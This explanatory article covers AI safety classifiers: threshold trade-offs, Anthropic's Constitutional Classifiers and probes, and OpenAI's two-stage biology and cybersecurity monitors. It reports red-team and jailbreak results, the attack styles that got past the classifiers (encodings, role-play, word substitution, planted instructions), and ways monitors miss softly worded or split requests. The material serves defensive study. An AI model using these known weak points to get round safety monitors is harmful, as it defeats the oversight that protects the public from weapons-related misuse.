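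When the harm was stated as a fact, the problem was largely the threshold. The scores separated those instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly, and after recalibration Llama Guard 3 missed 19% of the runs instead of 66%. Implied harm is more difficult to detect because its scores overlap with those of harmless instructions. The guards generally had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to catch most of it, which would make a household robot very annoying to use.

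These estimates of the trade-off between false alarms and misses are rough because the harmless set has only 71 items. Each flagged item adds 1.4 percentage points to the measured false-positive rate, so the researchers could not have set a 1% limit. With one item flagged, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7.6%. The 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 90% miss rate runs from 44% to 98%.

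The test may also be easier than real use in one respect. A simple classifier trained on the other tasks, using only which words appeared, reached an AUC of 0.97 on implied harm. The harmful and harmless versions must therefore differ in vocabulary, and a guard could learn those differences instead of what makes the instruction dangerous.

### Scores that pile up at zero and one

A false-positive limit is useful only if the guard's scores are spread out enough for adjusting the threshold to make a difference. Many newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. That reasoning probably determines the verdict in advance, so even a borderline request gets a score very close to 0 or 1.

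Suppose a guard assigns 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 80 of 100 harmful ones a score of 1, and all the rest a score of 0. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives a false-positive rate of 4% and a recall of 80%, while a threshold above 1 flags nothing. The developer therefore cannot calibrate the threshold to a false-positive rate of 1% or 2%.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found almost exactly this pattern in a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard that screens text and images. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

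Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, gives a score in one pass without writing out reasoning. Its scores were spread between 0 and 1, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning guard. Reasoning may still help with some inputs. At their ordinary settings, the reasoning guard was slightly better overall at screening prompts, mostly because it did better on image-only prompts.

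Saturated scores usually differ slightly, so a program can still rank them, but the ranking is unstable. In Karne's main experiment, the threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was within one hundred-millionth of 1. The guard's verdict changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne ran it three times and took the majority verdict. It had the best result of the seven monitors, with 153 misses, but this instability makes its result less dependable than those of the other monitors.

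### Recent detection rates at a 5% limit

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released a guard designed to give usable scores. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which returns 14 scores in one pass, one for each harm category. The highest is used as the overall score. The model learned its policy in training, so it doesn't take a written policy as input.

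The researchers compared Iris with seven open models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. For each model, they found the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, then did the same with a 10% limit. The table uses Qwen3Guard's more lenient setting, which counts the label "Controversial" as safe.

| Model | Safe requests flagged by default | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
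|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 5.1% | 62.3% | 70.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched Iris at the 10% false-alarm limit but fell far behind at 5%. By default it flagged 8.6% of safe requests, so meeting the 5% limit required raising the threshold to let some of them through. Those requests had scores about as close to 1 as many harmful requests, so the higher threshold let through both. Iris's recall fell by only ten percentage points between the two limits.

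Reflection had some advantages in this comparison because it wrote the policy, built the test and trained Iris on that policy. Most of the other models read the policy in a prompt, and Qwen3Guard applied its own policy. On public collections of requests, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, Iris, DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3-Flash performed about equally at their default settings.

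A 5% false-alarm limit is also loose for blocking requests on a public service. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, Iris running at that limit would flag about 640 safe requests for every harmful one it caught. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false flags, because the test's safe requests include deliberately difficult ones. Reflection intends Iris for sorting logged conversations for review, where a false flag takes a reviewer's time but doesn't block an answer. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations and to treat the default of 0.5 only as a starting point.

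Recall also varies widely between categories. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 82% of requests about biological weapons but only 61% of those about chemical weapons, its lowest rate in any category. Three of the other models caught 66% of the chemical weapons requests. Because Iris scores each category separately, a developer can set a lower threshold for chemical weapons alone and accept more false positives there.

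## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to screen only for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Iris covers 14 kinds of harm and did worst on chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in early 2025, and Anthropic deployed it with Claude Opus 4 that May. A successor followed in January 2026 and costs far less to run.

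Both versions are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on every question in the subject. These are much more dangerous than a trick that gets one question answered, because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them.

### Rules for what to block and what to allow

A classifier constitution is a set of written rules describing restricted and permitted content, which the developer uses to generate the classifier's training data. In the example that Sharma and colleagues published, restricted content includes acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks on orders.

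The permitted half is much longer. It lists ordinary chemistry, such as school experiments, cooking and batteries, and ordinary requests on other subjects, such as gardening advice. It also lists phishing scams, fake IDs and computer viruses, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. If its score also rose for requests about other crimes, the developer would have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and the classifier would then miss some chemical weapons requests.

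Some permitted entries, such as "purification of natural gas" and "accessing a college laboratory", use vocabulary that also appears in the restricted half. The classifier learns from these entries that a word like "purification" is only weak evidence of restricted content. The export-control SVM failed partly because its training data had no such examples.

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the data from the permitted half, keeping only a fixed pool of harmless text, and these classifiers caught far fewer attacks. The permitted data helps because the researchers set the threshold by limiting false positives. A classifier that has seen little permitted chemistry gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, so they have to set the threshold above those scores, and many attacks then fall below it.

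Because the rules are in ordinary language, Anthropic can move the boundary by editing them and retraining, as it later did for biology.

### Generating the training data

Anthropic generated synthetic training data for the classifier because no large collection of real requests for help with chemical weapons exists. A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote prompts for the rules in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful.

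The researchers then augmented the examples, changing the form of each text while keeping its meaning and label. They translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompts, rewrote the examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes in one example. Training on these variants can teach a classifier that a restricted request is still restricted in French or inside a role-play. API7's similarity filter, by contrast, gave restricted texts lower scores when they were in a different language from its stored examples. In general, recall at a fixed false-positive rate rose with the number of augmentations, the amount of training data, and the size of the classifier.

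Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks. The first prototype used these, but the later chemical weapons version did not, because the supposedly harmless examples from this source were too close to the restricted categories and made the labels unreliable. To limit false positives, Anthropic also included harmless queries written by contractors in the training data.

### One classifier for inputs and another for outputs

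The input classifier scores the whole input once, using the probability of its verdict. After every token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier gives a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The user sees the answer appear at normal speed, and the system cuts it off as soon as a score passes the threshold.

Since the system cannot take back a decision to stop, the number that matters after *T* tokens is the highest score so far:

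score = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

where *p*₁ is the score after the first token, and so on. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on the individual scores at first and gradually switched to this running maximum. A single high score is enough to end an answer, even if all the later ones would have been low.

A classifier can stop an answer after the user has already seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers cut 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 1.17% of these jailbreak attempts, the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

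The developer has to choose the two thresholds together, because a request fails if either classifier flags it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on the false-positive rate:

- an increase of 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages
- a rate of 5% on single WildChat messages
- an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that look more harmful than they are.

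The two 5% limits are loose for a public service, but they apply to collections with many borderline prompts. The rate on ordinary traffic was much lower.

### The automated test

Anthropic tested the chemical weapons version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including kinds of attack that were not in the training data. According to Anthropic, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The 86% is far higher than the 14% of the testers' prompts that got past safety training in the other experiment, because here the researchers had removed every prompt that failed against a model with no safety training.

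An attack counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, and at least two harmful ones. This is a low threshold, so some of the 4.4% of attacks that succeeded may have produced answers of little use. No single kind of transformation got answers to all ten test questions.

The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat site, a difference of 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifiers with three judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The judges let more attacks through, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples.

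The average understates the effect on chemists. On 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 26% on a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. People who ask questions that hard are probably professionals, whom wrongful blocks harm most.

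### Paid attackers and a public challenge

Generated attacks can only test what their designers thought of, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In the first programme, it invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated over two months. Anthropic's best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which is why it usually says "over 3,000 hours".

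The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. They submitted 113 reports, and no report contained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained more than six such answers. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report contained more than five answers, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

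In many of the high-scoring reports, testers exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some softened a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

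Sharma and colleagues used these results in a simple model of what an attacker could achieve. They assumed a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. They assumed an attacker using the guarded model would get fully detailed answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. The attacker then completes each step 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 2 in a million.

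The second figure, which the researchers call illustrative, deserves little weight because it assumes that the steps are independent and that there are no second attempts. A real person who failed at a step could ask again. The figure still shows why partial answers matter much less than complete ones when a task has many steps.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its record is weak evidence of how a usable system would perform. In February 2025, Anthropic put a demonstration version, limited to chemical weapons, on the public internet for a week. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. The most successful attacks used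 encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and planted instructions.

Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated users who kept triggering them. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker has more than a week.

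### Reading the question and the answer together

Judging inputs and outputs separately left gaps, because an answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to a particular request. Attacks that used these gaps often made the main model less capable. Anthropic found that some cut the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. Others lowered it much less, so Anthropic could not rely on this effect for protection.

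The January 2026 system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the model's response together with the input that led to it. In tests with human attackers, replacing the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier cut the rate of serious successes by more than half and also reduced refusals of ordinary traffic. Reading the two texts together gave the classifier more information, which allowed both rates to fall in a way that adjusting the thresholds could not have done.

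The disadvantage was that the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair. It also cannot flag a bad request until the main model has started to answer, whereas a classifier placed in front can block the request before the main model runs.

### A cheap classifier in front of a good one

To bring the cost down, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, give the cost as

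total cost = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first one passes on. They ignore harmful traffic because there is so little of it. If the first classifier adds 2% to the cost of running the main model, the second adds 25%, and *f* is 10%, the total is 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.5%.

A false positive at the first stage only adds some computation, but a false negative never reaches the second classifier. If the first stage flags 97% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 92%, and improving the second stage cannot raise that above 97%.

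In the 2025 study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. The two made different mistakes, so the weaker one cleared some harmless prompts that the stronger one would have flagged. The researchers warn that this advantage may disappear with real attackers, who only need to find prompts that reliably look safe to the weaker classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first one looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm.

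### Probes on the main model's internal states

The cheapest first stage uses work that the main model has already done. As a language model reads or writes each token, every layer of it produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ holds the activations at token *t*, and *w* and *b* come from training on labelled examples. The result is a logit, which can be any number. The function σ turns it into a score between 0 and 1, as in DonkeyRail.

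For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe saves the most computation on inputs, which make up most of the text. In a sample of Anthropic's traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

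The probe gives one score per token, and the developer has to combine them somehow. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first tried averaging the activations over the whole prompt. This probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changed the average, which is the same dilution that affects API7's filter. They got much better results with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

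*A*ₜ = 0.5 × *s*ₜ + 0.5 × *A*ₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the score at token *t* and *A* starts at zero. The prompt's final score is the highest value that *A* reaches. With token scores of 0, 0.8, 0 and 0, the average rises to 0.4 and falls away again. With 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, it goes to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 therefore ignores the isolated spike and catches the sustained run. The 2025 output classifier, which acted on its highest single score, would have treated them alike.

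The probe in the January 2026 system also uses a moving average. Its training addresses a mismatch between the labels, which describe whole exchanges, and the probe's task, which is to score each token as it arrives. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because half of the examples containing it are labelled "harmful".

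Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token according to how harmful the probe currently rates it:

weight at token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(*z*)

with *z* smoothed over 16 tokens and the sum taken over the exchange. If three positions have smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then rate the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily.

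The researchers compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, setting every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and nearly as well as the larger, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It worked best when it read every layer of the main model, and about 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, which is a drawback because the filter already bothers scientists.

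Anthropic also says probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal states. That may be true of this probe, but not of probes in general. In Karne's tests, the three monitors that read the main model's activations missed more of the softly worded requests than three of the four guard models did.

### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

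*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Averaging logits gives a confident score more influence than averaging probabilities. Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 0.60, a logit of about 0.4, and the classifier scores it at 0.999, a logit of about 6.9. The combined logit is 3.3, or a score of 0.97, whereas a weighted average of the two probabilities would be only 0.78. If the classifier had instead scored the exchange at 0.001, the combined score would be 0.05, and the user would never know that the probe had flagged it.

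Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that these two ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that pairing them let through fewer attacks than any other pair. They chose the weights for this comparison on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates it. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect on the conclusion is probably small. Karne had much less success with pairs of monitors, most of which missed the same requests.

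In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

### The four versions compared

Anthropic tested each design with human attackers and on real traffic. The first row of the table shows Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and the last column is calculated from the one before it. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

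| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Attack queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 53,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 114,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 198,000 |

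The vulnerability rate of 0.00505 is per thousand queries and is easy to misread as a percentage. The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, so the rate is 1 ÷ 198.

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the single-exchange classifier. It also costs 3.5% as much as the 2025 design, which added 23.7% to running costs. That works out to an added cost of about 0.8%, consistent with Anthropic's statement that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

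Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points measured in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more refusals in return for a system that needs much less compute. The figures come from different periods, so small differences between them may not be meaningful.

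Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes every query flagged in production, including any real attacks, so the actual false-positive rate may be a little lower. The system didn't refuse anyone that month because it was running in the background to collect these figures.

### What 1,700 hours of attacks can establish

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find by hand. Someone who spends an afternoon trying a few well-known tricks will almost certainly not find one.

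Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours does not show that they are extremely rare. If attackers found them at random, at a steady average rate of one per 580 hours of effort, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in that time. A small group working full time would put in 580 hours within a few weeks. Similarly, in 2025 the prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid attacks, but the public challenge then produced a universal jailbreak of the demonstration version in about 3,700 hours.

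The one high-risk vulnerability got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions, and its discoverer needed only 30 hours to find it. It did not meet the researchers' definition of universal, but an attacker who already knew part of the subject might not need the remaining answers.

The rate in the table is also very uncertain because it is based on a single find. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the 2025 design's 0.019. The attempts were not independent, since each attacker kept refining the same ideas. For the later campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and showed attackers the old questions with their marking schemes. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the final system may be better than its rate suggests,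 but the table does not prove it is better than the cascade.

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. But in June 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, a later model, and described the jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as potentially narrow (Willison, 2026). Besides using the classifiers, Anthropic monitors for jailbreaks that get through and pays people who report them, so that it can retrain.

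### Requests blocked for their format

An average refusal rate does not show which users' requests the classifiers block. Anthropic warned developers that the classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 can wrongly flag encoded data or a complex system prompt as an attempt at obfuscation.

The instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for their 2025 input classifier suggest how harmless text could get flagged. They tell the classifier to flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand, to err on the side of caution with suspicious text, and to check the system prompt for harmful content. Such rules made sense because encodings and role-play set up in system prompts were among the most successful attacks in the public challenge. But the same rules could also flag an unintelligible version label from a programmer's log, or a customer service bot's system prompt with pages of conditions about refunds.

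These false positives can be worse for a developer than for someone using a chat site. A chat user can reword a blocked message, but a system prompt goes out with every request, so one that triggers the filter could block all of an application's users at once. Those users would be unable to see or change the prompt.

Simplifying a system prompt is easy and may improve the main model's answers anyway, but the maker of a coding tool can hardly leave out encoded data, because its users work with it routinely. For such cases, Anthropic suggests detecting a block and automatically resending the request to the older Sonnet 4, which has different safeguards. Anthropic also suggests logging blocked requests to look for patterns, and it offers exemptions to vetted users in scientific research or dual-use fields.

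## OpenAI's topic classifier and second-stage monitor

Like Anthropic's cascade, OpenAI's system puts a classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one, but OpenAI's first classifier only identifies the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the system that guarded the reasoning versions of GPT-5 at their launch in August 2025. A fast topic classifier checks whether text concerns biology. If it does, a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, checks whether the text is dangerous. OpenAI later extended the design to cybersecurity, where it is harder to apply because attackers and defenders often need the same help.

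### Sorting by topic, then by threat

The monitor sorts the main model's answers using a taxonomy of biological threats. Its main categories are:

- Weaponization: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual use: help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine.
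- Low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

When the nursing student asks how manufacturers grow the weakened virus for a live vaccine, the topic classifier correctly flags the conversation as biology. If the main model answers with a general account of vaccine production, the monitor should place the answer in the low-risk category and let the student read it. If the answer is a working laboratory procedure, the monitor should block it.

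The system scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse weaponization requests and to give only general answers on dual-use topics.

A topic classifier is probably harder to mislead with soft wording than a classifier that looks for harm. The guard models in Karne's experiment missed many requests that only implied a harmful aim, but a question about growing a virus has the same topic however politely it is worded. However, a topic classifier also sends every harmless biology question to the monitor.

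### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published test results for each stage, carried over from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same classifiers.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell high-risk or weaponization content from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The monitor's test was deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk, so recall on more typical harmful content may be higher. OpenAI favoured recall over precision in both stages and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

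The monitor's precision is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say what share of the test cases were restricted. If half were restricted, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the permitted ones. If a fifth were restricted, it wrongly flagged about 11%. The card also omits the thresholds, the sizes of the test sets, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and the combined performance of the two stages. OpenAI keeps a fuller report internal, partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the thresholds, but an overall false-positive rate would help an attacker very little.

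Some of the best evidence comes from people who attacked the system. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 jailbreak reports, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and examined ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were not harmful. This is close to the measure Karne recommends, because it counts what the monitor catches after the main model has failed. However, the UK's AISI, which had details of the monitor that ordinary attackers lack, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching this jailbreak when it published the card.

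OpenAI had applied these safeguards as a precaution, without firm evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded that GPT-5 did not have that capability. In a randomized trial, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed a set of virology procedures, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The system therefore wrongly blocked biologists in 2025 to guard against a risk that GPT-5 probably did not pose. OpenAI still considers its later, more capable models risky enough to need the safeguards.

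### How errors combine across the stages

The system blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so their recalls multiply:

overall recall = *R*(topic) × *R*(monitor)

where *R*(monitor) is the monitor's recall on the harmful exchanges that reach it. With OpenAI's published figures, this gives 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. The two figures come from different tests, so 80% is only an illustration.

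Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 50,000 are about biology and 100 of those are harmful. The topic classifier flags 96% of the biology exchanges and 1.8% of the rest, which gives it the same 73.7% precision as OpenAI's. The monitor catches 83.8% of the harmful exchanges that reach it. It wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless biology exchanges and one in 10,000 of those on other subjects, since it should rarely mistake unrelated content for weapons content.

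| Type of exchange | Total | Sent to the monitor | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| Harmless biology | 49,900 | about 47,900 | 479 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 17,100 | 2 |

If the service blocked everything the topic classifier flagged, it would refuse about 65,000 harmless exchanges. The monitor clears all but 481 of them, which brings the final false-positive rate to about 0.05%. Precision is 14% because harmful exchanges are rare.

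If the monitor screened all one million exchanges, it would catch 84 harmful ones instead of 80. The topic classifier therefore lets about four more harmful exchanges through, but it means the service runs its expensive monitor on only 6.5% of the traffic.

Multiplying the two stages' separately measured recalls assumes that their misses are unrelated. Because the topic classifier misses so little, the range of possible overall recall is narrow. It runs from 79.8%, if the classifier missed only exchanges that the monitor would have caught, to 83.8%, if it missed only exchanges that the monitor would also have missed.

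### Why the topic threshold should be loose

As in Anthropic's cascade, restricted content that the first stage misses never reaches the second. A false positive uses little more than extra computation, so the developer should set a low threshold for the topic classifier and accept many false positives.

In the invented example, suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the topic classifier flags 99% of the biology and 6% of everything else. The system then blocks 83 harmful exchanges instead of 80 and makes only 19 more wrongful blocks. The main drawback is that the monitor runs about 41,400 more times, an increase of 64%. If the developer keeps lowering the threshold, at some point the extra runs outweigh the benefit of the few additional catches, and a classifier that flagged everything would save no monitor runs.

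The monitor's threshold is harder to choose because its false positives do reach users. Of the 481 wrongful blocks, 479 affect people asking about biology.

### Extending the design to cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). At first, classifiers scanned for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 as a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users, says the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

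OpenAI also wrote a cybersecurity taxonomy with the categories low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. OpenAI counts complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning as high-risk dual use, and stealing passwords or data from someone else's system as a harmful action. Harmful actions are hard to identify from text alone, because a company may hire someone to attack its own systems, and that person can use the same commands as a criminal.

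With GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI described the two-stage design for cybersecurity, using a monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It stopped moving suspicious users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages for customers whose data it does not retain and who had not joined its verified access programme. For customers whose data it does retain, OpenAI relied on monitoring and later action against accounts. It presumably treats the two groups differently because it cannot review conversations it has not kept.

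By July 2026, the GPT-5.6 family used the same monitoring design for both subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the complete two-stage system's recall on a set of difficult cases, but not its precision or false-positive rate.

| What the system checked | Biology recall | Cybersecurity recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

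A harmful exchange gets through only if both the prompt check and the answer check miss it. If the two checks' misses were unrelated, their miss rates would multiply, and the system would miss 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%) and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. It actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%.

In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point. OpenAI does not define "overall" recall, but if it counts every case that either check flagged, the two checks mostly miss the same attacks. A request that looks like legitimate security work probably gets an answer that also looks legitimate.

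OpenAI also reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, blocked about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models. That figure may include many false positives, so the safeguards did not necessarily catch ten times as many attackers. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience to users and let them easily retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex.

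AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in the stricter system in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. AISI had much more information about the safeguards than real attackers would. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

### Stopping an answer partway through

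GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheaper sibling Terra also introduced activation classifiers, which read the main model's internal activity, like Anthropic's probes. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because the patterns differ. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI applies them during generation as follows:

1. The activation classifier detects a pattern suggesting that the main model may be about to produce harmful content.
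2. The system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check determines whether the content really is harmful.
4. The system blocks the answer if it is, and otherwise resumes sending it.

A false positive at the first step therefore causes a pause instead of a refusal, provided the separate check gets it right.

OpenAI also uses activations to identify a conversation's topic, alongside an updated version of its older topic classifier. If either one flags a conversation on Sol or Terra, the monitor examines it. Using both should raise the first stage's recall, but it also sends more conversations to the monitor.

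### Patterns across conversations and accounts

A person can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across conversations or accounts, so OpenAI looks for patterns over time as well as scoring individual messages. An account that crosses a risk threshold can get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review.

Repeated checks make it difficult to attack the system for long. If each harmful message had an independent 50% chance of being flagged, about one attacker in 1,000 would send ten harmful messages without a flag. But false flags also add up for professionals who send many legitimate messages about security. An account threshold has to allow for that, or it will mostly identify heavy users.

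According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company may add monitoring to an account, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to seek verified access, restrict advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra itself refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally allow, and the monitoring system uses more context. Two customers can therefore send the same request and get different results because of their earlier behaviour.

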